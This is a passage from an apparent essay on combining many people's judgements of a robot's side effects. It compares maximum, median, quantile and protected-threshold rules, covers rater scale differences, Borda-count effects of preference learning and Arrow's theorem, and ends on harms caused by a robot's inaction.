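If people shared exactly the same metric and baseline, d_A and d_B would be equal and it wouldn't matter how a designer combined them. When they disagree, the maximum rule combined with a fixed limit on impact gives every judge a veto.

A veto is useful when one judge notices something that the others miss. Suppose a robot's plan would destroy a box of medical samples, and each judge has a 90% chance of failing to recognise the box. If 50 judges review the plan independently, the chance that they all miss the danger is only about 0.5%.

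The rule also blocks many harmless plans. If each judge independently accepts a plan with probability 0.95, the chance that all 50 accept it is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With 10 judges the chance is 60%, and with 100 it is 0.6%. For a plan to have a 50% chance of passing with 50 judges, each would have to accept it with probability 0.986.

This result depends heavily on whether the judges object independently. Suppose all 50 judges accept the same nine plans in ten, and each accepts the tenth with probability one half. The average judge still accepts 95% of plans, but now about 90% of plans pass all 50 judges. The maximum rule therefore rejects few extra plans if disagreement is concentrated in a few contested cases, but many if the objections are scattered mistakes.

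A designer can reduce mistaken vetoes by asking anyone who objects to look again. Judges with real objections can repeat them. If each judge has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless plan through a random slip, and slips on the second look are independent of the first, a judge objects both times with probability 0.25%. All 50 judges then accept the plan 88% of the time.

Repeating the question doesn't help with an eccentric judge who is sincere. Someone who regards a yellow light as a catastrophe, like the utility function in Armstrong's example, can block every plan that turns one on. With a weighted penalty instead of a limit, such a judge can even cause damage, because taking the maximum of the judges' ratings is cautious about each plan separately, but the robot still has to choose between plans. If one judge greatly overrates the impact of the slow route because it disturbs the air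 by the window, the robot takes the fast route and breaks the vase, as with the overestimate described earlier.

### Comparing different people's scales

The maximum of two numbers is meaningful only if both use the same scale. In *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, Xu and Davenport (2020) point out that, in the model for a single person, yes-or-no comparisons don't fix the metric's overall scale. So A's measure may be larger than B's in every case because of an arbitrary choice of units, and the maximum rule would then ignore B.

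Asking for numerical ratings doesn't remove the difficulty. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, note that some people use only the ends of a scale and others cluster their scores around a few values. They therefore write the severity of item i as rater j perceives it as

V_i^j = f_j(V_i)

where V_i is the item's underlying severity and f_j is a function specific to that rater. They assume that perceived severity rises with underlying severity, but they don't assume that different raters have a common scale. Earlier methods often assumed that raters differ by a constant shift or a stretch of the scale, and Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that real differences are often more complex.

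One proposal is to check raters in two ways. When a responsive rater gives a higher score, the item should be more likely to be a real violation, and the rater should score violations higher than harmless items. Violations are identified using either trained raters who follow guidelines or the judgements of other crowd members. This could identify careless judges of impact, but a crowd-based reference could also count against the one judge who recognises the medical samples.

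A designer can make the maximum independent of units by dividing each person's measure, d_j, by their tolerance, ε_j, which is the most impact they would accept. The combined measure is then the highest value of d_j / ε_j, and any value above 1 means that somebody finds the plan unacceptable. Multiplying all of one person's ratings by ten also multiplies their tolerance by ten, so the ratio stays the same. But the combined measure also depends on people's tolerances, which varied widely in the survey about wet walls and bumpy rides, so two people who agree on the size of a change can still disagree about the combined measure.

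### Medians, quantiles and protected thresholds

People may also exaggerate. A judge who dislikes a plan for reasons unrelated to its impact can report an impact of 100 and block it. Under the maximum rule, a false report can raise the result to any value, and no one else can lower it. Averaging doesn't solve this. If 49 judges report 0.2 and one reports 100, the average is about 2.2, which is still above a limit of 0.5.

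The median, or middle rating, would stay at 0.2. The economist Hervé Moulin studied rules like this in 1980. If all the judges want the result to be as close as possible to their own view, none of them gains by misreporting under the median. A judge whose view is below the median can change the result only by reporting a number above it, which moves the result further from that judge's view. The same argument works for any fixed position in the order of ratings, including the highest.

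However, a judge who wants to stop a plan may not care whether the measure is accurate, and so has a reason to report an enormous number under all of these rules. With the median, that number counts no more than any other rating above the middle, so exaggerators can't decide the result by themselves unless they make up about half the panel.

The median also ignores objections from an honest minority, which is a serious fault. A quantile between the median and the maximum is a compromise. With 50 judges, a designer could use the sixth-highest rating, so that six objections are needed to block a plan. If each judge independently accepts a harmless plan with probability 0.95, the plan passes 96% of the time, compared with 8% under the maximum rule, where one objection blocks it.

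Another option is to protect particular interests. The designer uses a quantile for most changes but lists some kinds of damage as exceptions, such as losing the only copy of one's work or losing access to the building. For these, the people who would suffer the damage keep their own thresholds, whatever the other judges think.

The table compares these rules in three cases, each with 50 judges and a limit of 0.5. Judges not mentioned in a case rate the impact at 0.1.

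| Rule | One judge gives a yellow light 100 | One judge gives the loss of her only research data 5 | Ten judges give the loss of the ramp they use 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Average | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Median | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Sixth-highest rating | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| Sixth-highest, with protected thresholds | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |

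The last rule gives sensible results in all three cases, but only because the designer knew that research data and ramps belonged on the list and yellow lights didn't. No rule that uses only the order of the ratings can distinguish the eccentric judge from the researcher, because in both cases one person gave a high rating and 49 gave low ones. The designer has to ask the judges for their reasons and decide which to accept. The list will also leave out some important kinds of damage.

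The choice of judges can matter as much as the rule for combining their judgements. Suppose 2% of the people in a building depend on the ramp. A random panel of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them, and then the robot may be allowed to remove the ramp even under the maximum rule. Protected thresholds help only if somebody finds the people affected and asks them.

### What training on pooled labels does

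Ordinary training combines everyone's labels in one dataset, discards the raters' identities and fits a single score, without explicitly using any of these rules. Li and colleagues object that developers often treat disagreement between raters as noise to average out. What the score represents depends on the question asked and the training method.

A model that minimises squared error on numerical ratings learns their average, and a model trained on yes-or-no labels with the usual loss learns the share of people who object. If 10 of the 50 judges object to losing the ramp, the second model predicts a 20% probability of objection. A designer who blocks only plans with a predicted probability above 50% has adopted majority rule, perhaps without intending to.

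Comparisons give a less obvious result. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the effect of hidden context, which is anything that affects people's answers but isn't in the data, such as who is answering. They showed that when there is hidden context, standard preference learning ranks options by a voting rule called the Borda count, which adds up how often each option wins against the others. In the Bradley–Terry model, the best fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal to its observed number. If every pair appears equally often, the option with more wins gets the higher score.

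Suppose 60% of raters don't use the ramp and 40% do, and all of them rank three events from most to least impactful. Those who don't use the ramp rank the broken vase first, then a scratched floor, then the loss of the ramp. Those who use it rank the loss of the ramp first, then the vase, then the scratch.

| Event | Wins against the vase | Wins against the scratch | Wins against the ramp | Total |
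|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken vase | – | 100% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Loss of the ramp | 40% | 40% | – | 0.8 |
| Scratched floor | 0% | – | 60% | 0.6 |

The model gives breaking the vase a higher impact than removing the ramp, so a robot that has to choose between them would remove the ramp to save the vase. The comparisons don't record that losing the ramp might be a disaster for 40% of the raters, while a broken vase is a nuisance to everyone.

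The model also ranks the loss of the ramp above the scratch, although 60% of raters ranked the scratch higher. If the designer had left the vase out of the data, the model would have ranked the scratch higher too. The relative impact of two events can therefore depend on what else the designer included.

Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual judgements, shows that no voting rule avoids all such problems. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single consistent ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet three conditions together: if everyone ranks one option above another, the combined ranking must too; the order of two options in the combined ranking must depend only on how people rank those two; and no single person may always determine the result.

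The theorem applies to rankings of impact as much as to rankings of value. Impact has an advantage only if people's rankings of it are similar enough. When everyone gives the same ranking, every reasonable rule returns it, so it matters a lot whether people share a metric. A designer can use ratings instead of rankings, but then has to work out how to compare different people's scales.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single score. A wide range can be a sign that people disagree, and a cautious system can act on the unfavourable end of it. In their tests, this made chatbots less vulnerable to prompts designed to get round their safety training. For impact, the unfavourable end is a high quantile, so the method could give the ramp users more weight without giving every judge a veto. Recording who gave each label is simpler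 still, and it lets the designer compare several rules on the same data.

### When doing nothing is the harm

All of these rules combine ratings of what the robot does, so they leave out people who are harmed when it does nothing. Suppose boxes block the ramp and a wheelchair user can't enter the building until the robot moves them. A colleague who arranged the boxes rates the impact of moving them at 0.6, above the limit of 0.5. Under the maximum rule, the robot leaves them where they are.

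The wheelchair user can't veto this decision, because under an inaction baseline, doing nothing has zero impact for everyone, including her. The maximum rule lets people who object to a change block it, but it doesn't let people who need the change block inaction. It is therefore cautious only for people who can live with things as they are. Adding more judges makes this worse, because each of them might block the change she needs.

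One response is to compare losses. If she loses 5 when the boxes stay and her colleague loses 0.6 when they are moved, the robot should move them, because that minimizes the largest loss. But the robot then has to know that she is better off with the ramp clear than blocked, so it needs to learn people's values, at least for this decision, and can't rely on impact alone.

The designer could instead change the baseline to one in which the ramp is always clear. Leaving the boxes would then have an impact of 5 for her, and moving them would have none. Her colleague could reply that the proper baseline is the room as he arranged it. Choosing either baseline depends on a view about what people are entitled to expect, so the disagreement about values would remain as a disagreement about baselines.

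Letting each person use their own baseline can leave the robot with no permitted option. Moving the boxes has an impact of 0.6 for the colleague, and leaving them has an impact of 5 for the wheelchair user, so both exceed the limit of 0.5. The designer needs a further rule for such cases. The robot could ask someone with the authority to decide, but the wheelchair user would have to wait outside for the answer. It could also choose the option with the lowest maximum rating, which is moving the boxes, but this only makes sense if both people's ratings are on the same scale.
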